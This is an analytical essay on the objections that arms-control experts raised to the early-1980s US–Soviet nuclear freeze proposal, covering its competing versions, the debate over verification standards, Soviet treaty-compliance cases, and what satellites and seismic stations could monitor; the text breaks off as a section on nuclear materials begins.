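# Arms-control experts' objections to the bilateral nuclear freeze

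## The freeze proposal and its expert critics

The bilateral nuclear freeze was a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, set it out in 1980 in a four-page paper, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." Both countries would stop at the same time, under verification, and then negotiate reductions. The idea became the center of a mass movement. The Reagan administration opposed it, and so did many strategists and arms-control professionals, some of whom had spent the 1970s defending treaties with Moscow. They objected that a freeze would be hard to verify, would preserve Soviet advantages, above all in missiles aimed at Europe, and would divert effort from negotiated reductions.

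Forsberg came to the subject from outside government. She started in 1968 as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm and later studied military policy at MIT. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she traced the freeze to her disappointment with SALT II, the 1979 treaty that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The SALT approach limited the number of weapons but let each side modernize within those limits. Forsberg thought the treaty was weak because it eliminated no new weapon, yet it met so much resistance that President Carter withdrew it from the Senate. In December 1979 she told a convention of some 600 peace activists to unite behind one demand that went further than cancelling a single weapon but stopped short of disarmament. It had to be "simple, effective and bilateral,"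 she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. According to Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, her draft assumed that the two arsenals were already at parity, meaning roughly equal overall even if each side led in some categories.

The fullest balanced account from the period is *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in the National Academy of Sciences' 1985 study of nuclear arms control. The chapter presents the supporters' case and then the critics' on each disputed issue, without taking a side. It names very few of the experts on either side, so the names below come mostly from journalism and advocacy of 1982.

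On March 10, 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution. In a poll that April, 74 percent of respondents favored a verifiable bilateral freeze. The House defeated one version by 204 to 202 in August 1982 and passed a heavily amended one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate shelved Kennedy's proposal that October. As the National Academies noted, these resolutions expressed the sense of Congress and had no force of law.

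### The weapons in question

Each superpower had about 20,000 to 30,000 nuclear warheads. Much of the public argument was about the smaller number of strategic weapons, which could strike the other country's homeland. Both sides had three kinds. Intercontinental missiles in underground silos were the most accurate, but the other side knew where they were. Missiles on submarines were less accurate and much harder to find. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, which made them poor weapons for a surprise attack. Most of the remaining warheads were for shorter-range missiles, tactical aircraft and battlefield guns.

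Which side was ahead depended on what one counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, a packet of press articles for members of Congress, reproduced these estimates from *U.S. News & World Report* of March 1982:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | 9,208 | 7,000 |
| Missiles and bombers to carry them | 1,944 | 2,498 |
| Missile payload, in million pounds | about 3.4 | about 11.8 |

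Even the warhead count depended on which weapons were included. Two months later, officials told the *Washington Post* that each side had roughly 7,500 warheads, because they had left out the bombs aboard bombers. The main factual dispute between freeze supporters and the administration was whether the two sides' forces were at parity overall.

The two countries also based their warheads differently. The *Post* reported that 72 percent of Soviet missile warheads were on land, compared with 22 percent of the American arsenal. This worried American planners because of missiles like the Soviet SS-18. Each SS-18 carried ten warheads, so 308 of them carried more than 3,000. In principle, one SS-18 could attack several American silos, so an attacker could hope to destroy more missiles than it used. But Hatfield concluded from the same facts that the Soviet Union was more vulnerable, because so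 much of its force was in fixed silos.

Strategists call a weapon "counterforce" when it is accurate and powerful enough to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can fire. These weapons were Forsberg's main reason for acting quickly. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early, on a warning that may be false. She and her supporters wanted to stop three American systems in particular: the land-based MX, the submarine-launched Trident II, and the Pershing II, an intermediate-range missile (able to cross Europe but not an ocean) that NATO planned to station in West Germany as part of its response to the Soviet SS-20. Feiveson and von Hippel, of Princeton, pointed out in *Physics Today* in January 1983 that President Reagan also had counterforce weapons in mind when he said that a freeze would "only codify existing Soviet advantages."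 Both camps expected the freeze to deprive the United States of its new counterforce weapons, but they disagreed about whether the country would be safer without them.

### What Forsberg's freeze would have stopped

The "Call" outlined the freeze, and Forsberg added detail in *A Bilateral Nuclear-Weapon Freeze*, published in *Scientific American* in November 1982, while voters in several states were deciding on freeze referendums. Later sections call the proposal defined by these two texts the comprehensive freeze. The National Academies drew the following terms from both texts.

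Under the freeze, neither country could make plutonium or uranium-235 for weapons, fabricate or assemble warheads, or test nuclear weapons. Neither could test, produce or deploy any type of missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The ban on aircraft would be narrower, covering only new types, or additional planes, designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons. Neither country could modernize its existing weapons.

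Under the freeze, crews could still maintain existing forces, fit new parts, and replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type, until a later agreement removed it. Some reactors would also have to keep running under safeguards, because thermonuclear weapons contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and each side would need to top up its stock. Forsberg provided for these specially safeguarded facilities in her article, but insisted on a complete halt because it would be easier to verify.

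The freeze would have allowed either navy to build a new submarine for each old one it retired, provided that it armed the new one with existing missiles. Both countries could also keep improving their non-nuclear air defenses and their means of hunting submarines. The 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles would stay in force.

Dual-capable systems, the aircraft, missiles and guns that can deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons, were the hardest problem for the freeze. Neither superpower was going to stop making fighter-bombers. Freeze supporters offered three options. The two countries could keep building such systems in purely conventional versions, or they could replace old ones with new ones one for one. If neither rule proved verifiable, they could exclude the vehicles and control only the warheads. Supporters never settled on one option, and it is a fair criticism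 that a negotiator working from the "Call" in 1982 would not have known which to propose.

### One name, several freezes

Kennedy and Hatfield left out nearly all of this. Their resolution committed the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" on warheads, missiles and other delivery systems. It called for special attention to destabilizing weapons, and for later reductions through annual percentages or some equally effective means. It did not mention fissile material, replacement parts or submarines. Members of Congress could vote for this language and also for funding the MX, and some did. Forsberg recalled in her 1987 interview that the House approved the MX three weeks after it passed the freeze, with much the same majority, and that this "tore up" the movement.

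Other versions of the freeze differed from Forsberg's. The resolution that the House passed in 1983 would have extended the freeze to air defenses against bombers and any system that would threaten missile submarines, both of which Forsberg had left unrestricted. The proposal that the Soviet Union took to the United Nations in October 1983 would have let each side keep testing missiles it had already deployed. Forsberg wanted all missile tests to end, partly so that generals would gradually lose confidence in a first strike.

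The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) described a still more modest freeze. The Federation, a lobbying group of scientists that had endorsed the Kennedy-Hatfield text, expected a "negotiator's pause" of about five years, limited to what the two sides could verify. It argued that the awkward questions about replacing old bombers and submarines could wait that long. In a related paper, the Federation treated the freeze as a presumption that the parties would stop everything except what negotiators saw no way to stop or what would hopelessly complicate the rest of the agreement.

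Because of this confusion, the two sides sometimes argued about different freezes. The columnist George Will and the defense analyst R. James Woolsey objected that a freeze would ground new American bombers and leave Soviet air defenses free to improve. Will added that new Soviet attack submarines could keep hunting American missile submarines. Both objections were accurate about Forsberg's freeze. The Federation of American Scientists replied that no one would negotiate a general halt to the arms race without also restraining such defenses. But Forsberg's supporters had deliberately left conventional defenses out of their proposal because they judged the threat from them to be small and did not want to complicate the agreement. Critics then pointed out that including them would make the freeze harder to verify and slower to negotiate.

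Throughout the dispute, supporters could answer almost any single objection by pointing to a version of the freeze without that defect, but it is much less clear that any one version escaped all of the objections. Critics, in turn, tended to attack whichever version was weakest. Reagan, for example, complained that a freeze did not go far enough, treating it as a plan to keep existing numbers of weapons. Forsberg protested that she wanted to end the production of new types and then cut the numbers.

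No one had the authority to settle what "the freeze" meant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a conservative critique, treated the "Call" as a basic text behind the state and local petitions. That was reasonable, though most signers had endorsed only a sentence or two. As late as November 1982, the Federation of American Scientists held a hearing to clarify the various freeze concepts and what could realistically be frozen. The National Academies stated that nobody had produced an "authoritative" detailed text, so they had to choose a version to analyze and used Forsberg's from *Scientific American*.

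### Who the experts were

Arms-control professionals had proposed freezes themselves. In 1964 William Foster, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, offered the Soviet Union a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and aircraft. It would have allowed one-for-one replacements and placed monitors at declared factories. Moscow refused, arguing that it would be stuck in an inferior position. Gerard Smith, who held the same post under President Nixon, favored opening the SALT talks with a plan he called "Stop Where We Are," and in 1970 the Senate voted 73 to 6 for a mutual halt to strategic deployments. The experts who opposed Forsberg's freeze therefore already knew the idea. By 1982 they fell into roughly four groups.

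Reagan administration officials believed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union. In an interview reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, Richard Burt, who directed politico-military affairs at the State Department, said that the Soviet Union led by most measures of strategic capability and that a freeze would make the gap permanent. Secretary of State Alexander Haig called the freeze bad defense policy and bad arms-control policy. These officials wanted deep cuts to equal levels before any freeze, an approach named START after the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks that opened in June 1982. Because they thought the Soviet forces were larger, they expected Moscow to cut more. Eugene Rostow, who then headed the arms control agency, called this "unequal reductions to equal levels." Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner also put cuts before a freeze in a rival resolution.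 Edward Rowny, the chief START negotiator, argued that a freeze would remove any Soviet incentive to accept cuts. The physicist Edward Teller, an adviser to Reagan, went further and predicted that the United States would not exist in 1990 if the freeze went through.

A second group of critics had supported SALT, and many of them accepted that the two sides were roughly equal. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had worked on nonproliferation in Carter's State Department, told *Time* in March 1982 that the freeze was not the right idea. He argued that the type of weapon matters more in a crisis than the number, and that a freeze might leave both countries holding dangerous types while forbidding them to move to safer ones. Unlike Burt's main objection, this one does not depend on who is ahead. Other SALT supporters thought such a broad agreement would probably take several years to negotiate,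 and preferred to ratify or update SALT II. Cyrus Vance, Carter's former Secretary of State, answered *Time*'s question about the movement by urging a rapid return to SALT, and his published reply did not address the freeze itself. In the Senate, moderates who disliked both START and the freeze proposed a "build-down," in which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one.

Some specialists shared these doubts and endorsed the freeze anyway. The National Academies described SALT supporters who saw it as a way to push Reagan back to the negotiating table, and others who hoped it would lead to partial freezes. Marvin Goldberger, a physicist and the president of Caltech, said that he could find "much to argue about" in any of the bilateral freeze proposals but that this was not what mattered. He saw the freeze initiatives as an attempt by the public to get its leaders' attention,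 and he expected orderly and verifiable reductions to follow immediately. People who reasoned as Goldberger did would not withdraw their support over a technical flaw in Forsberg's terms.

Other experts thought the freeze was good policy in itself. Besides Forsberg, they included Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, who called it an important first step and "a perfectly safe one" because each side's deterrent was already secure. Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, argued that the freeze could meet the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze's standard for verification, which was that monitoring should match the seriousness of the possible violation. When Woolsey mocked the freeze in the *Washington Post*, Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, and the weapons physicist Herbert York replied in the paper within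 two days.

The Federation of American Scientists also published a list of people with arms-control experience who had endorsed the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution. It included the former CIA director William Colby, the physicist Hans Bethe, and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II for Carter. The list is good evidence that the profession was divided but poor evidence of support for Forsberg's terms, since people could endorse "decide when and how" whether they wanted her freeze, a five-year pause, or just a president who would negotiate.

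According to Forsberg, expert critics also influenced the Democratic Party. In her 1987 interview, she faulted the party for not making the arms race a major issue in the 1984 election. She said its leaders had taken the advice of "traditional arms-control experts" who told them that the freeze was unworkable and that modernization should continue. She claimed that by modernization the experts meant better weapons for fighting a nuclear war, though Nye would have said he meant weapons less likely to start one.

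## How much verification was enough

Specialists on both sides of the freeze debate accepted that nobody could verify an arms treaty completely. In a June paper on the START proposal, the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an ability no one could attain. They spoke of "adequacy" instead, and graded their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low. Two experts could therefore agree about what American satellites would detect and still disagree about signing a treaty, because one wanted more proof than the other.

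### Two standards of proof

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used the standard of adequate verification. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says a treaty met this standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance, and would do so in time for the United States to respond effectively. Freeze supporters said their proposal met the same standard as the SALT treaties.

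Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the main argument for this standard when he defended SALT II before the Senate in 1979. He said that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind." Cheating that was small enough to escape notice would gain it too little to justify the political risk, and the United States would notice in time to act if the cheating was large enough to change the military balance. On this view, verification is adequate if it can detect any violation large enough to matter. Critics can reply that Brown underestimated how much the Soviets could hide or how much smaller violations would matter.

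The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also considered how hostile the two states were, how easily the injured side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. Counting those benefits means that whether verification is adequate depends partly on the treaty's value. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs. Brown would feel about a husband who was "adequately faithful." Brown answered that "it would depend upon the alternative offered."

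The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective." Rostow laid down two principles. First, American negotiators would choose strategically important limits before working out how to verify them, even if verification required more than National Technical Means, the satellites, radars and other tools that a country uses from outside the other's territory. Second, they would seek provisions that let them detect real threats in time and made ambiguous situations less likely. According to *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Dewey 1987), the practical result was a new emphasis on on-site inspection.

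The demand about ambiguity made the standard stricter. Suppose a satellite photographs trucks leaving a missile plant that is supposed to be closed. They might be carrying new missiles or old machinery. Under the adequate standard, the question of what they are carrying is serious only if the trucks could be part of a militarily important program. Under Rostow's standard, a treaty that keeps raising such questions is a poor one, even if each turns out to have an innocent answer. SIPRI thought the change of wording was mostly symbolic, since no treaty could remove all ambiguity and officials would still have to decide how much to tolerate. That is true, but the two camps' dispute was about how much to tolerate.

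SIPRI's chapter used an existing division of American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school cared about violations that changed the military balance. Gerard Smith, for example, dismissed the Reagan administration's charges against Moscow because he saw no substantial military significance in them. The "legalistic" school cared about every violation, on the grounds that a government that breaks small promises may break large ones, and may be testing whether anyone will object. The "metaphysical" school presumed that the Soviets were cheating and wanted proof that they were not. Its motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Since this is true by definition, even if the Soviets had hidden nothing, no monitoring system can satisfy a person who reasons this way.

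SIPRI clearly preferred the substantive school, and it placed the Reagan administration between the legalistic and metaphysical ones. The legalistic worry still deserves an answer, because governments learn about each other from small cases.

### Why doubt seemed reason enough

According to the National Academies, the administration held that the verification problem was sufficient reason by itself to oppose the freeze. Its argument, which many conservative writers shared, had three premises and a conclusion:

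- The Soviet Union is a closed society, so its government can hide violations.
- The United States is an open society, so its government will comply.
- Violations that the United States fails to detect could matter militarily.
- Serious doubt about Soviet compliance is therefore enough reason to refuse the treaty.

*Nuclear Freeze?*, a September 1982 editorial in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued, for example, that the United States was very unlikely to detect secret Soviet production of 20-foot cruise missiles without full-time access to the entire Soviet Union. Freeze supporters did not deny that the Soviet government was secretive, but they argued that a whole weapons program, with its factories, crews and tests, would be harder to hide than one missile.

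In support of the premise about American compliance, Dewey pointed out that Moscow could check on the United States by reading newspapers and following congressional hearings. The Heritage Foundation critique of 1982 argued that a government with a stake in a treaty tends to convince itself that the other side is complying. Under SALT I, American representatives raised suspected violations in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for such complaints. The Soviet representatives said the Americans were wrong, and the Americans eventually dropped the matter. But officials would also drop a complaint after a good answer, and the Heritage account assumed that the violations were real. A broader fear was that Americans would relax under a freeze while the Soviet Union pressed ahead. *Freeze verification*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed this view to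 hardliners and replied that a freeze would gradually weaken Soviet confidence in fighting a nuclear war.

The military premise was the most disputed. People who thought nuclear weapons served mainly to deter nuclear attack could tolerate a fairly large secret addition to an arsenal, because the other side could still retaliate, but those who thought nuclear superiority gave a government leverage could not. Dewey worried that Moscow might suddenly reveal hidden weapons during a crisis. SIPRI observed that people's views on this question usually went together with their standard of verification, so arguments that sounded technical were often about what nuclear weapons were for.

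Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the United States would be safer without the treaty. Without a freeze, the Soviet Union could openly build everything it might have built secretly under one. The critics answered that the United States would then be building too, whereas under a freeze that only one side kept, it would have given up its new missiles and received less than Moscow had promised. Doubt alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, and officials also need to compare what the Soviet Union could add secretly under a freeze with what both countries would add without one.

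The National Academies described some critics who applied the same standard of adequate verification that they had applied to SALT and still doubted that a comprehensive freeze would meet it. They worried mainly about warhead assembly, small delivery systems and dual-capable systems. They also expected both governments to reject inspections thorough enough to remove those doubts. Their objections would have remained even if the administration had gone back to the SALT standard.

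### The Federation's reply

Freeze supporters addressed how much verification was enough most directly in the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), an editorial in the group's September newsletter. The Federation estimated that the explosive force of 400 one-megaton bombs would devastate either country. It said that each side could deliver at least that much even after a surprise attack, and that secret additions would not change this. It therefore saw the risks of cheating as mainly political. Each side would worry about who was moving ahead, and if the United States caught the Soviet Union cheating, the arms race would resume in a more dangerous atmosphere.

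Freeze supporters thought the danger lay in new counterforce missiles rather than in larger numbers, so they could urge a quick halt to production while holding that extra weapons meant little. They argued that neither side could make a new type reliable enough for that role without testing. A long series of missile tests is hard to hide, so a cheater would mostly end up with more copies of what it already had.

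The Federation also argued that the two governments would judge the odds of detection differently. It quoted Brown, who thought that "a somewhat less than even chance" of detection would probably seem prohibitively risky to a Soviet planner, especially given the likely American reaction. American analysts described anything below 50 percent as "low confidence," so a provision they considered poorly verified might still deter the Soviets from cheating.

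The planner would also be cautious because he would not know everything that American intelligence could detect, and an accident, a defector or a dissident might expose the project years later. His government would have signed the treaty to bind the United States, and discovery might release the Americans from it. The Federation used the strategist Herman Kahn's term "type III deterrence" for the fear of making the other side angry. It expected the United States to react much more strongly to secret cheating than to an open withdrawal.

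The Federation's own standard, based on all this, was that the United States should be able to verify the most significant parts of a freeze with high confidence. For the remaining provisions, low-to-moderate confidence in the short term would be enough, provided the chance of detection over the long term was above 50 percent.

Brown's remark gives this standard some support, but it was a judgment about Soviet psychology, and he qualified it with "probably." He also tied the planner's caution to the expected American reaction, so a 40 percent chance of detection might not deter a planner who expected a mild one.

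Brown also saw a political difficulty. SIPRI discussed a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, which its advocates called adequately verifiable if the United States could detect secret production exceeding 10 percent of the current American stockpile over ten years. That allows 1 percent a year, which SIPRI estimated was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons, presumably of designs that use less material than the average warhead. Brown remarked that a president accused of tolerating so many illegal bombs a year would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so this objection has force even if the military reasoning is sound.

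### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not taken from an intelligence estimate, shows how the Federation's claims about detection and military significance fit together. Suppose the United States has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret Soviet warhead program, which counts as low confidence. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that the program goes undetected for five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance of discovery is about 83 percent. If the program makes 200 warheads in that time, it increases an arsenal of 25,000, the middle of the range for each side, by 0.8 percent.

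Two Ohio State University researchers made a similar calculation in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). A new weapon had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing the weapon at each stage, they wrote, it would miss it at all four only about 6 percent of the time.

The weakest assumption in both calculations is that each chance of detection is independent of the others. A program that escapes detection in its first year may be somewhere nobody is looking, in which case it will probably escape in the second year too. Suppose that half of all secret programs are never found for this reason, while the other half face a 60 percent chance of discovery each year. The average chance in the first year is still 30 percent, but the chance of discovery within five years falls from 83 percent to about 50 percent,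 and it never rises above 50 percent however long the freeze lasts.

The yearly chance of detection may also change. In 1979 the United States lost monitoring stations in Iran that had followed Soviet missile tests. That April, the New York Times reported that Brown expected it to take about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II adequately. The Soviets could also reduce the chance deliberately. According to *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the same SIPRI book, they began encrypting the radio data from their missile tests in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could intercept. This is a problem for the Federation's argument, which relied on Soviet planners not knowing the full extent of American monitoring.

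Discovery may also come too late or leave important questions open. In the example, the program has a 49 percent chance of lasting two years unnoticed. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of SALT II, said that analysts needed more than two years to determine the characteristics of the Soviet SS-19 missile. It also pointed out that SALT II allowed a new missile to be at most 5 percent larger in volume, although the United States reportedly knew the volumes of existing Soviet missiles only to within about 10 percent.

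One objection to the 0.8 percent figure is that it treats all warheads as alike. If the Soviet Union put the 200 extra warheads on accurate missiles and aimed two at each American silo, it could threaten 100 silos, or nearly a tenth of the American total. The SS-18 force alone already had enough warheads to aim almost three at every silo, however, which weakens this objection. A more serious objection is that the percentage depends on the arsenals staying large. If the reductions planned to follow the freeze had eventually brought each side down to 1,000 warheads, the same 200 would have been a 20 percent addition. The Federation's argument about military significance is therefore strongest at the start of the process and weakens as the two sides disarm.

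### The Soviet record

Critics supported their doubts with lists of Soviet violations. *Reason* stated as fact that Moscow had tested nuclear weapons above the size limit set in 1974, replaced SS-11 missiles with the larger SS-19 in defiance of SALT I, stockpiled SS-16 missiles and encrypted test data in defiance of SALT II, and used toxins known as "yellow rain" in Laos and Afghanistan. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress his own long list, which included the encryption charge.

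Some of these charges have held up better than others. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic signals, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the measurements consistent with Soviet compliance. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on a definition, so the SS-19 was more clearly contrary to American expectations than to the agreement's text. SALT II permitted encryption except where it impeded verification, but gave no clear test for when it did. Biologists later identified many samples of yellow rain as bee droppings, although the American government did not withdraw its accusation. None of the charges on the magazine's list, even if true, described a secret nuclear force large enough to change the balance, though the alleged stockpile of SS-16s came closest.

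Some critics thought this kind of legal scrutiny missed the point. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the alleged infractions mattered for what they revealed about Soviet attitudes, including what Moscow felt it could exploit, legally or not. This is a reasonable way to study an adversary but an unfair test of compliance, because it can count lawful conduct as evidence of bad faith. SIPRI warned that governments, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes.

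The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a much clearer violation. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct defensive missiles. By Dewey's figures, the Krasnoyarsk radar was 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory. He wrote that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it. The United States identified it in 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. According to Crisis Magazine's *Slings and Arrows Verification Isn't the Issue*, the Senate voted unanimously that the radar violated the treaty, and defenders of the treaty such as Robert McNamara agreed. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the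 violation to the Soviet legislature. His government had by then agreed to dismantle the radar.

The episode partly supports the adequate standard. The United States found the very large radar before the Soviets had finished it, and it never went into operation. The episode is harder to reconcile with the Federation's account of deterrence. The Federation expected the odds of detection to approach 100 percent for major, long projects, yet the people who ordered the radar built it even though they must have known that satellites would eventually see it. They may have thought they could defend it as a space-tracking station, or expected a weak American response.

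Critics thought the response was weak. *Crisis* complained that Reagan had taken no action in proportion to the offense. Dewey said that Moscow had suffered almost no political or military penalty for its violations, while talks and trade continued. But in 1986 Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations as a reason, and American officials later refused to conclude a strategic arms treaty until Moscow dealt with the radar. The violation did have consequences, but Moscow did not admit it until six years after its discovery. A Soviet planner who foresaw that sequence would have been less frightened than the one Brown imagined.

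The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence for the critics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its program, partly behind a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States questioned Moscow about the outbreak in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

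A closed society had therefore concealed the scale of a very large program for 14 years after the treaty took effect in 1975. If the West had had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it each year, the program would have had less than a 1 percent chance of staying hidden that long. The Federation had correctly named accidents and defectors as ways such secrets come out. But the accident produced only a suspicion, which Soviet officials could deny, and the defector arrived ten years later.

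The discovery also didn't provoke the anger that the Federation had predicted cheating would cause. In 1990 the American and British governments raised the matter with Moscow in private, partly to avoid damaging their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Heritage critique had warned that governments would convince themselves that the other side was complying. In this case Western leaders believed the evidence but didn't make it public, which would deter a cheater little more than if they had convinced themselves that the Soviets were complying.

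The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program, but that does not mean it could have hidden a nuclear program of the same size. Biological weapons do not need reactors or missile silos, and the equipment that grows them can pass for vaccine equipment. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so there was no large American stock to make a secret Soviet one look small. The comprehensive freeze most resembled the biological treaty in its ban on making warheads, which are small and assembled indoors. The administration expected to have very low confidence in verifying that ban, even with intrusive inspections. Supporters could not answer this objection by pointing to the SALT treaties, because those treaties had counted launchers to avoid counting warheads.

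## What inspectors and satellites could have monitored

Critics trusted the ban on making warheads least, but other parts of the freeze were much easier to monitor. SALT I had counted launchers partly because, as the Congressional Research Service observed, little else could be monitored. The freeze would also have covered testing and production. In a December 1982 brief, the Service ranked deployment as the easiest of these activities to monitor. It said that tests of complete missiles were also easy to monitor, but production and component testing were not.

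In the September 1982 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, staff members Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas sketched a "model freeze" and described how the United States would check each provision. The Federation's *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983) contains excerpts from a hearing that the group held on March 7 of that year, mainly on nuclear materials, test bans and the freeze as a whole. The Federation chose the witnesses but asked two outsiders to help question them. One of the two, William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment, a former deputy national security adviser, doubted much of what he heard.

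The table lists the main items, roughly from easiest to hardest, as the two sides saw them in 1982 and 1983.

| Frozen activity | Sign of a violation | Means of detection | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying silo missiles and missile submarines | New silos, new hulls in shipyards | Photographic satellites | Spare missiles for reloading silos |
| Flight-testing missiles | Rocket plumes, radio data, falling warheads | Warning satellites, listening posts, radars | Component tests, "scientific" rockets |
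| Testing warheads underground | Seismic waves | Seismic stations | Small or muffled explosions |
| Making plutonium and enriched uranium | Reactor heat, very large plants | Satellites, international inspectors | Compact enrichment plants, existing stocks |
| Producing missiles | Activity at assembly plants | Satellites, visits to suspect plants | Hidden plants, legal spare parts |
| Deploying mobile and cruise missiles | Bases, support vehicles, exercises | Satellites, aircraft, ships | Small missiles, easy to hide |
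| Adding dual-capable aircraft | Special training and security | Satellites, intercepted signals | One aircraft can carry either kind of bomb |
| Making warheads | Activity at warhead plants | Satellites, inspectors | Small objects, assembled indoors |

### Deployment and testing

Satellites could monitor missile silos and submarines because silos take a long time to dig and don't move, and submarines take years to build in a few known shipyards. American analysts had already counted both from satellite photographs for the SALT treaties, and few critics of the freeze disputed that they could continue to do so.

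A more specific worry was that the Soviet Union could reload its SS-17 and SS-18 silos. These missiles used a "cold launch," in which gas pushed the missile out of the silo before its engine fired. Because the silo survived, a hidden stock of spare missiles nearby might give the Soviet Union a second salvo. The Congressional Research Service noted that experts disagreed about how long reloading would take. SALT II had dealt with the problem by banning rapid-reload systems and extra missiles at launch sites, and a freeze could have kept those rules.

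Photographs of a silo reveal little about improvements to the missile inside. Paine and Karas conceded that smaller modifications would be hard to detect, because crews could still replace defective parts. They relied on limits on flight tests to prevent major modifications.

The United States could follow a Soviet long-range missile test almost from beginning to end. Satellite photographs showed the preparations. Infrared sensors on three early-warning satellites detected the rocket's plume, while other satellites and listening posts in Norway, Turkey and western China collected its signals. Radars in Alaska and on a ship tracked the warheads as they fell toward the Kamchatka Peninsula or the Pacific. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that proving a new design or a major modification took 20 to 30 firings, so a cheater would have had to evade all these instruments many times.

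Critics could object that some tests would not look like missile tests, since engineers might test components separately or launch a rocket and call it scientific. The Congressional Research Service replied that component tests would give a government less confidence in the finished weapon than full missile tests, so missing them would matter less. The model freeze added another difficulty because it allowed some tests of existing missiles and defined a "new" missile by percentage changes in size and performance. Critics of SALT II already complained that American measurements were too rough for such a rule. Forsberg's ban on all missile tests avoided this problem.

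For underground nuclear tests, the hearing had numbers. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, estimated the smallest Soviet explosion that seismic stations could reliably identify:

| Where the explosion takes place | Stations outside the Soviet Union only | With 15 stations inside as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rock | About 1 kiloton | Well below 1 kiloton |
| Soft rock | About 2 kilotons | Below 1 kiloton |
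| A large underground cavity | About 10 kilotons | About 1 kiloton |

A cavity muffles an explosion because the blast spreads out before it reaches the rock. Sykes treated testing in a cavity as the worst case of cheating. A hidden test of 10 kilotons would not have been trivial, since the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Stations on Soviet soil would have made the most difference against a determined cheater. In the test-ban negotiations of the late 1970s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to place unmanned stations on one another's territory and to allow on-site inspections where an exchange of data did not settle a suspicion. Paine and Karas thought at least half of the details remained to be worked out.

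Seismologists also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, mainly by comparing the strength of long and short seismic waves. Sykes said a colleague had managed this for every one of 1,000 events above his thresholds. He estimated that in 1963 Americans could identify Soviet tests with the same confidence only down to about 20 kilotons. Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, pointed out that negotiations had collapsed that year over four additional on-site inspections. He suspected that the improvement in seismology since then was worth far more than those inspections would have been.

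Dewey described critics' fear that if the Soviet Union kept testing undetected while the United States obeyed a ban, only Soviet weapons would improve. Under the model freeze, monitoring was expected to limit a cheater to occasional explosions of very low yield. That is a good answer to the critics for the large warheads on strategic missiles, which nobody could have tested at full power in secret. It is weaker for the fission device that sets off such a warhead, because weapons designers can learn a good deal about it from an explosion of a few kilotons.

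### Nuclear materials and factories

Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, told the hearing that the existing stocks of plutonium and weapons-grade uranium were so large that no hidden operation could add to them significantly. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, agreed with most of this and discussed each kind of plant in turn.

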